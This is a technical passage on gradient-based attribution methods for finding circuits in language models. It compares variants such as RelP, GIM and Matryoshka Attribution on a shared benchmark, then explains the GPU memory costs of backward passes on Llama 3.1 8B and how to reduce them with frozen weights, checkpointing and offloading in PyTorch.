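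The temperature matters less than the other two changes. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Edin and colleagues scored GIM on Gemma-2 2B by removing the input tokens that GIM ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction worsened. The full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the constant denominator, and 0.09 without the halving.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backwards through the layers. The method needs no second prompt. The researcher chooses how much of the score goes to the query, key and value paths at each head, and how much goes to the gate and the other factor at each neuron. By default, the query, key and value paths get 25%, 25% and 50%, and the two MLP factors get 50% each, the same shares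 that AttnLRP's halvings produce.

Anthropic's attribution graphs also freeze attention weights and normalization denominators. An error term makes up for whatever the transcoders miss, so the output on the studied prompt stays the same. Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to RelP without training anything. They call the linearized network a replacement model, and its nodes are the model's own neurons.

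### A gradient of a different function

The main objection to all these methods is that their scores describe a replacement model, which agrees with the original on one prompt but responds differently to changes. In the SiLU example at z = −2, the true slope is −0.091 and the constant factor is +0.119, so the replacement's output rises with z where the original's falls. Removing a component also usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. Activation patching includes this effect, but a constant denominator leaves it out.

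Treating attention weights as constants discards the most information. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the indirect object identification task, some heads matter because they change where later heads attend. A replacement model with constant attention weights assigns no attribution to this effect. Edin and colleagues criticize earlier LRP methods for discarding this information.

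The paper that proposes the half rule also calls it an oversimplification. The rule assumes that both factors of a product depend equally on the component in question. If one component supplies the factor 2 and another supplies the factor 3, setting either to zero lowers the product by 6, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly. The half rule gives each component a score of 3. These scores add up to the output, but each is half the effect of setting that component to zero.

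Supporters reply that the replacement model is used only to choose the components, and that the tests use the original model. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the metric was the logit difference between the plural and singular verb. For each of four sentence types, they computed scores on 300 pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then ran the original model on 40 new pairs, with all the remaining neurons fixed at their average activations.

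About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and replacing their activations with averages removed nearly all of that behaviour. RelP reached this level with one backward pass and fewer neurons than ten-step integrated gradients. For connections between neurons, the best version of RelP also blocked the gradient at the MLP blocks in between, so that each score covered only the direct effect. With this version, about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour.

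They also changed neurons directly, using prompts such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups by apparent meaning and scaled each group up or down in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

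The reply convincingly supports the choice of components, but it doesn't validate the size of any score. A neuron with a RelP score of 1.2 may belong in the circuit even if patching it doesn't change the logit difference by 1.2. Individual scores still need to be compared with the effects of real patches. *RelP* makes this comparison on the two-names task, where the method's gains over attribution patching were large for MLP outputs and the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs.

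Jantsch and colleagues made the comparison for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also on the two-names task. The correlation with patching was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was 0.39. They attribute this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

They also tested whether to hold attention constant by varying the share of the score that goes to the content paths (the values and the non-gate factor) rather than the paths that control attention and gating. The best content share was 50–70% for scoring input tokens. For scoring heads and neurons it was about 20%, and performance dropped sharply above that. A method that sends everything through the content paths may therefore work for tokens but rank heads badly.

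### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are the two-names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and ARC, a set of school science questions. For each method, it keeps the highest-scoring components at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and sets the rest to their values on a corrupted prompt. It then measures what fraction of the full model's logit difference the circuit produces.

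The benchmark's error score averages how far these fractions are from 1, so lower is better. Its performance score averages the fractions themselves, so higher is better. A circuit can score above 1 on performance by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer.

Arora and colleagues report these errors for connections between components in Llama 3.1, using the best-performing variant of RelP:

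| Method | Two names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

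RelP beat both versions of integrated gradients on average but only tied with edge attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient. Its advantage on single neurons therefore didn't carry over to connections between whole heads and MLP blocks.

Changes to the gradient make a bigger difference on the performance score than on the error score. For connections, Edin and colleagues report average performance scores of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for IG-inputs and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. On the error score, GIM was about level with integrated gradients. They suggest GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, since the performance score uses the signs of the attributions and their error score ignores them.

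The *Matryoshka Attribution* paper by Arora and colleagues tests more variants on whole heads and MLP blocks. These are average performance scores on the benchmark's validation data:

| Method | Performance score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| RelP with the ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 |
| IG-inputs, ten steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
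| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

A random ranking scores about 0.25. AttnLRP and GIM let the gradient reach the queries and keys but halve it on the way. With one backward pass, they match ten-step integrated gradients. Letting the gradient through without the extra halving helps much less. AttnLRP and GIM are therefore both better defaults than RelP for heads and MLP blocks.

RelP scored 0.25 on the two-names task in GPT-2 small, the same as chance, even though its estimates for that model's MLP outputs and residual stream correlate well with the effects of real patches. Both results can hold because each correlation covers one type of component, while the benchmark ranks heads and MLP blocks together. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution mainly about the MLP blocks.

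### Learning the ranking by gradient descent

Matryoshka Attribution, published in September 2026, uses the ordinary gradient but takes it many times, with a different part of the model patched each time. Every component gets a mask weight α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of two activations:

```
a_blend = α · a_clean + (1 − α) · a_corr
```

The derivative of the metric with respect to α is the gradient at the blend times (a_clean − a_corr). This is the attribution patching formula, evaluated in a partly patched model.

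Each mask weight is sigmoid(s + c), where s is the component's learned score and the shared number c makes the weights add up to a randomly drawn circuit size k. Because this sum is fixed, raising one score lowers the other weights, so only differences between components matter. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step changes each score in proportion to α(1 − α) times the amount by which the component's gradient-times-difference value exceeds the average.

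Suppose four components have products of 3, 1, 1 and −1, and k is 2. All the weights start at 0.5, the average product is 1, and α(1 − α) is 0.25, so the scores change in proportion to 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Averaging this step over all circuit sizes gives the link to integrated gradients mentioned earlier.

The benchmark results are consistent with the proof. A variant that adds up these products without updating the mask scored 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, and training the mask raised the score to 2.06. In later steps, each gradient comes from a model in which the low-ranked components are already mostly patched, so a component's score can reflect which others are present, unlike a score from a single gradient on the clean prompt.

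Matryoshka Attribution takes a moderate amount of compute. Ranking heads and MLP blocks took 500 backward passes per task, and ranking connections took 5,000. The gradient methods used 100 to 1,000 examples per task, with one backward pass each, or several for integrated gradients. But Matryoshka Attribution produces only one ranking for a whole task, while RelP or AttnLRP can score the components on a single prompt.

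On the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the version for connections had a performance score of 5.6 and the next method 1.95. These scores aren't comparable with the errors of 0.08 to 0.16 above. A score of 5.6 means that, on average over circuit sizes, the circuits produced 5.6 times the full model's logit difference, so their average error must be at least about 4.6. Training maximized the logit difference. The resulting circuits show which components push towards the right answer, but they favour that answer far more strongly than the model does, so they don't reproduce its behaviour.

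Arora and colleagues discuss this weakness of the performance score and add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

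## How much memory does the backward pass need?

All the attribution methods described so far run at least one backward pass. On a model with billions of parameters, memory often decides whether that pass can run at all. Several things compete for the GPU's memory:

- the model's weights
- the saved tensors, which PyTorch keeps from the forward pass for the backward pass
- the parameter gradients, if the parameters require them
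- the activations that the researcher caches in order to score them
- the gradients of those activations
- the logits.

This section uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as its example, running in 16-bit precision (two bytes per number) on one prompt of 2,048 tokens. The model has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons per layer. Its 8.03 billion parameters take 15.0 GiB. A GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a GB, and a MiB is 2^20 bytes.

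### What PyTorch saves for each operation

PyTorch's *Hooks for autograd saved tensors* explains that the autograd graph holds references to tensors that Python would otherwise delete, and never copies them. If f(x) = x·x and a program computes y = f(f(f(x))) without gradients, only x and y remain in memory at the end. With gradients, the graph also keeps f(x) and f(f(x)).

The extra memory needed for a backward pass grows with the number of layers. In *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, Bhatia and Dangel (2024) measured a stack of convolution layers in which every intermediate tensor took 512 MiB. With trainable weights, each extra layer added 512 MiB. When PyTorch recorded nothing for a backward pass, at most three of these tensors were in memory at once, however many layers there were.

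PyTorch lists its derivative formulas in one source file. For the operations in a transformer, they require the following:

| Operation | Values the backward pass needs |
|---|---|
| Addition | none |
| Product of two activations | both activations |
| Activation times a frozen weight matrix | the weight matrix, already in memory |
| Softmax, ReLU | the output |
| SiLU, GELU, squaring | the input |
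| Layer normalization | the input, and its mean and scale at each position |

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so PyTorch saves nothing for the stream itself. It uses memory for the operations inside each block.

### Frozen weights

A linear layer computes y = xW, where x is the input and W the weight matrix. If g is the gradient of the metric with respect to y, the two gradients that a backward pass could compute are:

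```
gradient for x = g Wᵀ
gradient for W = xᵀ g
```

Only the gradient for W uses x. If the weights don't require gradients, PyTorch doesn't need to save the layer's input. The attributes of `grad_fn` confirm this:

```
x = torch.randn(4, 3, requires_grad=True)
W = torch.randn(3, 5, requires_grad=True)

y = torch.mm(x, W)
y.grad_fn._saved_self      # x

W.requires_grad_(False)
y = torch.mm(x, W)
y.grad_fn._saved_self      # None
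y.grad_fn._saved_mat2      # W, needed for x's gradient
```

Bhatia and Dangel found the same behaviour in PyTorch's fully connected layers, but not in its convolutions, which keep their input even when the weights are frozen. The formula file suggests this is because convolutions have a joint formula for the gradients of the input and the weights. A matrix multiplication has a separate formula for each operand, so PyTorch can avoid saving values needed only for a gradient it won't compute. Some specialized linear kernels also have joint formulas, so it's worth running this check on the device that will run the model.

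Even when a linear layer doesn't save its input, a neighbouring operation may save the same tensor. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, Bhatia and Dangel measured 7.83 GiB whether all the parameters or only the input required gradients. When only the input required gradients, replacing the convolutions with versions that drop unneeded inputs reduced memory only to 7.78 GiB, because PyTorch saves the output of each ReLU, which is also the next convolution's input. Replacing the ReLUs as well reduced it to 5.24 GiB. A transformer with ReLU neurons has the same overlap in its MLP blocks. Llama doesn't, because PyTorch saves the two factors of the gated product but not the product itself, which is the input to the next weight matrix.

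A program can count the saved tensors of a whole model by registering a function that PyTorch calls each time it saves one. Several operations may save the same tensor, so the code below counts each block of memory once. It also leaves out the weights. `run_to_metric` stands for the forward pass.

```
weights = {p.untyped_storage().data_ptr()
           for p in model.parameters()}
saved = {}

def pack(t):
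    s = t.untyped_storage()
    if s.data_ptr() not in weights:
        saved[s.data_ptr()] = s.nbytes()
    return t

with torch.autograd.graph.saved_tensors_hooks(pack, lambda t: t):
    metric = run_to_metric(model, embeddings)
print(sum(saved.values()) / 2**30, "GiB")
```

### The saved tensors of Llama 3.1 8B

One number per position and stream dimension takes 2,048 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 16 MiB. One number per position and neuron takes 56 MiB. With frozen weights and a fused attention kernel, which computes attention as a single operation, the formulas give these totals for each layer:

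| Part of the layer | Saved tensors | MiB |
|---|---|---|
| Two normalizations | the residual stream, converted to 32 bits, twice | 64 |
| Attention | queries, keys, values and output | 64 |
| MLP | SiLU's input, SiLU's output and the factor it multiplies | 168 |
| Total | | 296 |

The saved tensors take 9.25 GiB over 32 layers, more than half of it for the MLP blocks. The normalizations take 64 MiB instead of 32 MiB because Llama's code converts the stream to 32-bit precision before squaring it.

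The modified backward passes of RelP and similar methods need less memory. If a method treats the normalization's denominator as a constant, its backward pass only divides by it and doesn't need the stream, which saves 2 GiB in this example.

Bhatia and Dangel's measurements give a rough check on this count. They ran Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions, on eight texts of 256 tokens, also 2,048 tokens in total. With only the normalization weights trainable, memory peaked at 28.26 GiB during the forward pass, or about 13 GiB without the model's weights. That is more than the 9.25 GiB calculated here. Making the normalization weights trainable accounts for about 1 GiB of the difference, and the logits and explicit attention patterns may account for most of the rest.

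### Parameter gradients

If the parameters require gradients, `.backward()` stores gradients that take as much memory as the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, these gradients take another 15.0 GiB, and attribution never uses them.

Leaving the weights unfrozen also increases the memory taken by saved tensors, because PyTorch must then keep the inputs to the linear layers. These are the input to the query, key and value matrices, the input to the attention output matrix, and the inputs to the MLP's matrices. Together they take 104 MiB per layer, or 3.25 GiB across all layers. Bhatia and Dangel's figures imply a similar increase. The 28.26 GiB they measured was 0.91 times the peak with all parameters trainable, so that peak must have been about 31 GiB, or 2.8 GiB more.

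Freezing the weights also saves time. In one test, a forward and backward pass took 1.39 seconds with all parameters trainable and 1.13 seconds when only the input embeddings required a gradient, the usual setting for attribution.

`torch.autograd.grad` with a list of activations avoids the 15 GiB even on an unfrozen model, but not the 3.25 GiB, because PyTorch determines what to save during the forward pass, before the program specifies which gradients to compute. Calling `model.requires_grad_(False)` before the forward pass avoids both.

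The prompt in the Mary and John example has only 14 tokens. At that length, the saved tensors of Llama 3.1 8B take about 65 MiB, but the parameter gradients would still take 15 GiB, so freezing the parameters is the only memory saving that matters.

### Cached activations and gradients

Caching the residual stream once per layer takes 32 × 16 MiB = 512 MiB. Caching the MLP activations takes 32 × 56 MiB = 1.75 GiB. Caching the gradients of both as well doubles the total from 2.25 GiB to 4.5 GiB.

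Attribution patching also needs the activations from the other prompt, so a program that keeps all activations and gradients until the end holds three sets, or 6.75 GiB. Replacing each gradient with its score as soon as the gradient is computed avoids storing the third set.

A cached activation takes no extra memory while the graph holds the same tensor, as it does for the queries, keys and values in fused attention. The cache keeps these tensors in memory after the backward pass has released the graph. The residual stream and the MLP activations usually need extra memory, because the graph holds the stream only as a 32-bit copy and, with frozen weights, doesn't hold the product of the two MLP factors. `clone()` always makes a new copy, while `detach()` shares the original's memory.

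A cached activation that still has a `grad_fn` also keeps the part of the graph that produced it in memory. If the program caches the clean run without `torch.no_grad()`, and the embeddings require a gradient, the clean run's saved tensors stay in memory too. No backward pass releases them, so the mistake adds up to 9.25 GiB of memory use without changing any score.

### Explicit and fused attention

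An explicit implementation first computes the attention pattern, a tensor of all the attention weights, and then multiplies it by the values. The softmax's derivative needs the pattern, and so does the gradient for the values. PyTorch therefore saves a tensor with one weight for every head and every pair of positions:

```
32 heads × 2,048 × 2,048 positions × 2 bytes = 256 MiB per layer
```

The 32 layers together take 8 GiB. Some implementations compute the softmax in 32-bit precision and convert the result back to 16 bits. PyTorch then saves both versions, which takes 768 MiB per layer and 24 GiB in all.

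A fused kernel produces the output without ever storing the whole pattern. It computes a block of attention weights, adds their contribution to the output, and discards them. In the backward pass it computes the weights again, block by block, from the queries and keys. According to PyTorch's formulas, the backward step of its memory-efficient kernel uses the queries, keys, values, output and a tensor called `log_sumexp`. This last tensor holds the logarithm of the softmax's denominator for each query, so the kernel can recover any single weight without computing the others:

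```
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) − log_sumexp(i))
```

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, `log_sumexp` is 2.408, and the first weight is exp(2 − 2.408) = 0.665. `log_sumexp` has one number per head and position, or 65,536 per layer, compared with 134 million weights in the pattern. Including the queries, keys and values, explicit attention stores 304 MiB per layer for the backward pass, and the fused kernel stores 64 MiB.

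With a fused kernel, the attention pattern isn't a tensor in the graph, so a hook can't read it, replace it or receive its gradient. This affects Nanda's attention pattern scores, the QK fix in AtP*, and GIM, which changes the softmax's gradient. With explicit attention, the patterns take 8 GiB, and caching their gradients takes another 8 GiB.

For scores that use the ordinary gradient, a program can recover the missing quantities after the backward pass. A head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors v_j, each multiplied by its weight A_ij. If g_i is the gradient with respect to that output, the chain rule gives:

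```
∂M/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j
```

The program caches the queries, keys, values and output gradients, then computes the pattern and its gradient for one layer at a time and keeps only the scores. It must cache the queries and keys as they enter the attention operation, after Llama has rotated them to encode position. Activation patching of the pattern itself still needs an explicit softmax, and so does GIM, because GIM's scores depend on a gradient that the fused kernel doesn't compute.

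### When memory peaks

Saved tensors build up layer by layer during the forward pass. During the backward pass, PyTorch releases each operation's saved tensors after using them, unless the program sets `retain_graph=True`. With frozen weights, memory use therefore peaks at the start of the backward pass.

At that point the logits are in memory too. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so logits for all 2,048 positions take 501 MiB. The metric depends on only two logits, but the backward pass still creates a gradient with the same shape as the full tensor. If the program computes logits for only the last position, they take about 250 KiB.

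For attribution patching with fused attention, frozen weights and both kinds of activation cached, the example runs as follows:

1. After the clean run, the weights and the clean activations take 17.2 GiB.
2. The corrupted forward pass adds 9.25 GiB of saved tensors, 2.25 GiB of cached activations and 0.5 GiB of logits, for a total of about 29 GiB.
3. The gradient of the logits brings the peak to nearly 30 GiB.
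4. Going backward, each layer releases 296 MiB of saved tensors and adds 72 MiB of cached gradients. Once the program has also dropped the logits, about 22 GiB remains.

Explicit attention in 16-bit precision would raise the peak to about 37 GiB.

When parameters are not frozen, memory peaks at the end of the backward pass, at about 37 GiB. It stays high throughout the pass because each layer's parameter gradients take 416 MiB, about as much as the saved tensors that the layer releases. If the program doesn't clear `.grad` before the next prompt, the 15 GiB of parameter gradients are still in memory when the new forward pass builds its graph, and the peak rises to about 49 GiB. A script can therefore finish its first prompt and run out of memory on its second.

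`torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()`, which Bhatia and Dangel used for their measurements, returns the peak GPU memory occupied by tensors. It doesn't show when the peak occurred. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Deleting Tensors in Context Save for Backward* suggests printing `torch.cuda.memory_allocated()` between steps to find that out.

### How each item grows

The figures below are in GiB, for one prompt:

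| Item | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.0 | 15.0 | layers × width², roughly |
| Parameter gradients, if not frozen | 15.0 | 15.0 | layers × width², roughly |
| Saved tensors, fused attention | 9.25 | 37 | batch × length × layers × width |
| Attention patterns, if explicit | 8 | 128 | batch × length² × layers × heads |
| One cached set of residual streams and MLP activations | 2.25 | 9 | batch × length × layers × width |
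| Logits at all positions | 0.5 | 2 | batch × length × vocabulary |

Doubling the model's width doubles the size of the saved tensors but quadruples that of the weights, so weights take up a larger share of memory in wider models. If head size stays the same, a wider model has more heads, so the attention patterns also grow with width.

Bhatia and Dangel's measurements show the effect of batch size. They ran Mistral 7B, which has the same depth, width and number of neurons as Llama 3 8B, on 16 texts of 256 tokens instead of eight texts. Its peak was 36.17 GiB, again with only the normalization weights trainable. Subtracting the memory for the weights leaves about 23 GiB, or 1.7 times Llama's 13 GiB for twice as many tokens. Mistral's smaller vocabulary is part of the reason the ratio is below two.

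Prompt length affects memory most when attention is computed explicitly. In the Llama example, the attention patterns take more memory than all the other saved tensors combined once the prompt exceeds about 2,400 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the longest input Llama 3.1 accepts, the pattern of a single layer would take 1 TiB, while one copy of the residual stream would take 1 GiB.

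## How can the backward pass be made to fit?

In the running example, attribution patching on Llama 3.1 8B with a 2,048-token prompt peaked at nearly 30 GiB of memory, twice the size of the model's weights. A 24 GiB GPU can hold the model but can't run this backward pass. The program can avoid storing much of the data beyond the weights, and it can recompute most of what remains or move it off the GPU.

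### Free savings

Freezing the parameters removes the 15 GiB of parameter gradients and 3.25 GiB of saved layer inputs. Computing logits only at the last position removes a 501 MiB tensor and its equally large gradient.

The caches are the next target. The example holds residual stream and MLP activations from both runs, 4.5 GiB in all, but the score needs only the difference between them. A forward hook can subtract during the corrupted run and drop the clean copy immediately:

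```
def score_later(name):
    def hook(module, args, out):
        diff = clean.pop(name) - out.detach()
        def on_grad(g):
            scores[name] = (diff * g).sum(-1)
        out.register_hook(on_grad)
    return hook
```

Here `clean` is the dictionary of activations from the clean run. The backward pass calls `on_grad` when it reaches the activation, and the program keeps one score per position. The one remaining set of cached tensors takes 2.25 GiB. Scoring only the MLP activations needs 1.75 GiB.

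The graph can also start late. In a frozen model, the recording starts wherever the program first sets `requires_grad` on a tensor. If only layers 16 to 31 matter (counting from 0), a hook can set it on the input of layer 16:

```
def start_graph(module, args):
    x = args[0].detach().requires_grad_(True)
    return (x,) + args[1:]

layers[16].register_forward_pre_hook(start_graph)
```

The first 16 layers then save nothing, which frees 4.6 GiB. The gradient at each later layer stays the same, because it depends only on the operations after that layer.

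The graph can also start partway through the prompt. The two versions of the Mary and John prompt share their first nine tokens, so every attribution patching score at those positions is zero. A program can run the shared tokens once without gradients, keep each layer's keys and values (the KV cache), and record the graph only for the remaining five tokens. *GBC* (2026), which traces influence between cooperating AI agents, saves memory this way by running the prompt without gradients to get the KV cache and then turning gradients on. For two 2,048-token prompts that differ only in their second half, the saved tensors in the Llama example fall from 296 to about 164 MiB per layer. The reduction is less than half because the attention kernel still saves keys and values for every position.

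The part without gradients should run under `torch.no_grad()`, not in inference mode. Inference mode is slightly faster, but PyTorch doesn't allow tensors created in it to be used in operations that autograd records later.

### Gradient checkpointing, step by step

Gradient checkpointing discards saved tensors during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. With one checkpoint per layer, it works as follows:

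1. In the forward pass, the program runs each layer and keeps only its input, the residual stream (16 MiB in the example).
2. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer again from the stored input and keeps its saved tensors this time (296 MiB).
3. The backward pass uses them to turn the gradient at the layer's output into the gradient at its input.
4. The program discards them and continues with the layer below.

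The 32 stored inputs take 512 MiB, and only one layer's saved tensors are in memory at a time, so the total is 808 MiB instead of 9.25 GiB. Attribution patching then needs one extra forward pass, for a total of three forward passes and one backward pass. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass because each multiplies by every weight matrix once, so the total compute rises by about a third.

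A checkpoint can cover several layers or only part of one. The classic scheme, which Chen and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2016, splits n layers into about √n segments. If each of 32 layers saves one tensor of the same size, eight segments of four layers store 8 segment inputs and recompute 4 tensors at a time, so memory holds 12 tensors instead of 32. Andreas Griewank's 1992 paper on reverse-mode differentiation, cited in *Know What You Need* (2026), had already achieved logarithmic growth in both memory and recomputation.

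The assumption of equal sizes doesn't hold for transformers. The tensors stored inside one Llama layer take 18.5 times as much memory as its input, so segments of four layers need 8 × 16 + 4 × 296 = 1,312 MiB, more than one-layer segments need. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gradient checkpointing*, as a general rule a segment should be large enough that the tensors at its boundaries are small compared with those stored inside it. Checkpointing only the addition in `(a + b) * c` saves no memory, because the multiplication stores the sum anyway.

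In selective checkpointing, the researcher supplies a policy function that determines whether PyTorch keeps each operation's output, recomputes it or, in the newest version, moves it to CPU memory. A post by PyTorch (2025) reports a memory saving of about 50% from recomputing only pointwise operations, which treat each number separately and therefore take little compute. The saving is smaller for Llama with frozen weights, according to the count below. For long prompts, the attention operation's output is the most useful to keep, because the compute needed to reproduce it grows with the square of the prompt length.

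| Scheme for 32 layers | Memory for the backward pass | What runs twice |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpointing | 9.25 GiB | nothing |
| Keep the outputs of matrix multiplications and attention | 6.4 GiB | mainly pointwise operations |
| Keep only the attention outputs | 1.3 GiB | everything except attention |
| Eight segments of four layers | 1.3 GiB | every layer |
| One segment per layer | 0.8 GiB | every layer |

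A checkpointing policy keeps the output of any operation it marks for saving, even if no backward step needs it. PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025) therefore warns that a policy that keeps everything stores more tensors than using no checkpointing.

### PyTorch's two variants

The function `torch.utils.checkpoint.checkpoint` has two implementations, and the argument `use_reentrant` selects one.

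The reentrant variant runs the segment without recording anything. During the backward pass, it runs the segment again with recording on and starts a second backward pass inside the first. This design doesn't support `torch.autograd.grad` or the `inputs` argument of `.backward()`. A user who tried the combination, in *Why doesn't torch.utils.checkpoint.checkpoint work with torch.autograd.grad?*, got an error that recommends `.backward()` instead. Attribution code meets other limits as well:

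- Activations that a hook caches in the forward pass have no history, so `retain_grad()` fails on them.
- At least one input of the segment must require a gradient. In a frozen model whose embeddings don't have the flag, the segment gets no gradients, and PyTorch only prints a warning.
- According to PyTorch, a `detach()` inside the segment makes the backward pass raise an error. RelP and similar methods put several in every layer.

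The non-reentrant variant records the graph as usual but replaces each saved tensor with a placeholder. When the backward pass first needs one of these tensors, PyTorch reruns the segment, fills the placeholders in order, and stops once all are filled. In a Llama layer, the last placeholders to be filled are those for the two factors of the gated product, so PyTorch doesn't have to rerun the multiplication by the final MLP matrix, which accounts for about a quarter of the layer's weight multiplications.

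This variant supports every way of running the backward pass, including `torch.autograd.grad`. PyTorch recommends it and asks programmers to pass `use_reentrant=False` explicitly.

Checkpointing is less attractive when many backward passes run through one graph, because PyTorch clears recomputed tensors immediately after use, even with `retain_graph=True`, so each pass recomputes the segments. GradDrop on a 32-layer model would add 32 forward passes. The newer context manager `GraphExecGroup` limits recomputation to once per segment, but only for backward calls that cover separate parts of the graph, so it doesn't help GradDrop.

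### Hooks run again

The recomputation calls the model's modules, and therefore their hooks, a second time. A hook that only reads activations should ignore the second call. The `score_later` hook above instead fails with a `KeyError`, because the first call already removed the clean activation from the dictionary.

Other hooks give wrong results without raising an error. Suppose a hook adds each activation to a running total used to compute a mean. In a checkpointed Llama layer, the recomputation passes the attention block and stops inside the MLP block, before that block has an output. The hook on the attention output therefore runs twice and the hook on the MLP output runs once, so the attention means are double their true values, while the MLP means are correct.

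A hook that stores activations without detaching them also uses more memory, because its second call stores a recomputed activation whose autograd history keeps the recomputed saved tensors in memory. These tensors, which checkpointing was supposed to discard, accumulate as the backward pass moves down the layers.

The argument `context_fn` solves these problems. It returns two context managers, and PyTorch runs the original pass inside one and the recomputation inside the other. The second can set a variable that the hooks check:

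```
state = {"recomputing": False}

@contextlib.contextmanager
def recomputing():
    state["recomputing"] = True
    try:
        yield
    finally:
        state["recomputing"] = False

y = checkpoint(layer, x, use_reentrant=False,
    context_fn=lambda: (contextlib.nullcontext(), recomputing()))
```

Each reading hook then starts with `if state["recomputing"]: return`.

A hook that changes activations must do the opposite and act identically both times. Many programs remove a patching hook directly after the forward pass, to keep it from affecting the next run. With checkpointing, the recomputation then runs without the patch. Here is a small case, in which a layer doubles its input and squares the result, and a hook adds 1 in between:

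```
double = torch.nn.Linear(1, 1, bias=False)
double.weight.data.fill_(2.0)
double.requires_grad_(False)

def layer(x):
    return double(x) ** 2

x = torch.tensor([[3.0]], requires_grad=True)
handle = double.register_forward_hook(lambda m, args, out: out + 1)
y = checkpoint(layer, x, use_reentrant=False)   # (2·3 + 1)² = 49
handle.remove()
torch.autograd.grad(y.sum(), x)                 # 24, should be 28
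```

The square's derivative is twice its input. The input was 7 in the forward pass, so the correct gradient is 2 × 7 × 2 = 28. The recomputation runs without the hook, so the input is 6 and the gradient comes out as 24. The output of 49 still comes from the patched run, so the metric looks right.

PyTorch doesn't detect this because its default check compares only the number of saved tensors and their shapes, data types and devices, which are the same in both runs. The only other setting, `"none"`, turns the check off, and the reentrant variant has no such check. Setting `debug=True` doesn't help, since it only adds detail to error messages.

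The check does catch some mistakes. If the removed hook had multiplied the activation by a mask, the forward pass would have saved the mask, the recomputation would save one fewer tensor, and PyTorch would raise a `CheckpointError`. In *Checkpoint() doesn't work with use_reentrant=False*, a user traced such an error to mixed precision, in which PyTorch switches data types between operations, though the same code ran under the reentrant variant.

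In a real model with one checkpoint per layer, the wrong values stay within the patched layer, because every later layer starts from an input that the patched run stored. The gradients are therefore right at later layers but can be wrong at the patched layer and all earlier ones.

The fix is to remove the hook only after the backward pass:

```
handle = double.register_forward_hook(lambda m, args, out: out + 1)
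try:
    y = checkpoint(layer, x, use_reentrant=False)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(y.sum(), x)        # 28
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The hook must also use the same data in the forward pass and the recomputation. If it reads the patch from a global variable and a loop changes that variable before the backward pass, the gradient is wrong even though the hook is still attached. Passing the patch to the checkpointed function as an argument avoids this, because PyTorch keeps the arguments for the recomputation.

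### Moving saved tensors off the GPU

PyTorch can call one user function when it saves a tensor (the pack hook) and another when the backward pass needs it (the unpack hook). A pack hook, which the previous section used to count saved tensors, can also copy the tensor to CPU memory and return the copy. The unpack hook copies it back. The context manager `save_on_cpu`, in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.graph*, does this for every tensor saved by operations inside it.

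For attribution, "every tensor" is too many. The saved tensors include the frozen weight matrices, so `save_on_cpu` also copies the weights to the CPU and back, although the originals never leave the GPU. A pair of custom hooks avoids this, using the set of weight addresses from the previous section's code:

```
def pack(t):
    if t.untyped_storage().data_ptr() in weights:
        return t
    return t.device, t.cpu()

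def unpack(saved):
    if isinstance(saved, torch.Tensor):
        return saved
    device, t = saved
    return t.to(device)

with torch.autograd.graph.saved_tensors_hooks(pack, unpack):
    metric = run_to_metric(model, embeddings)
```

If two operations save the same tensor, this code copies it twice. Two operations in Llama's normalization save the residual stream, so the code needs somewhat more than 9.25 GiB of CPU memory.

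Transfers are slow compared with recomputation. At 25 GB per second, a realistic speed for a common PCIe 4.0 connection, moving 9.25 GiB takes 0.4 seconds each way. A forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 tokens needs about 33 trillion operations, which takes roughly 0.2 seconds on a GPU that sustains 150 trillion per second. Checkpointing would therefore add about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.8 for offloading.

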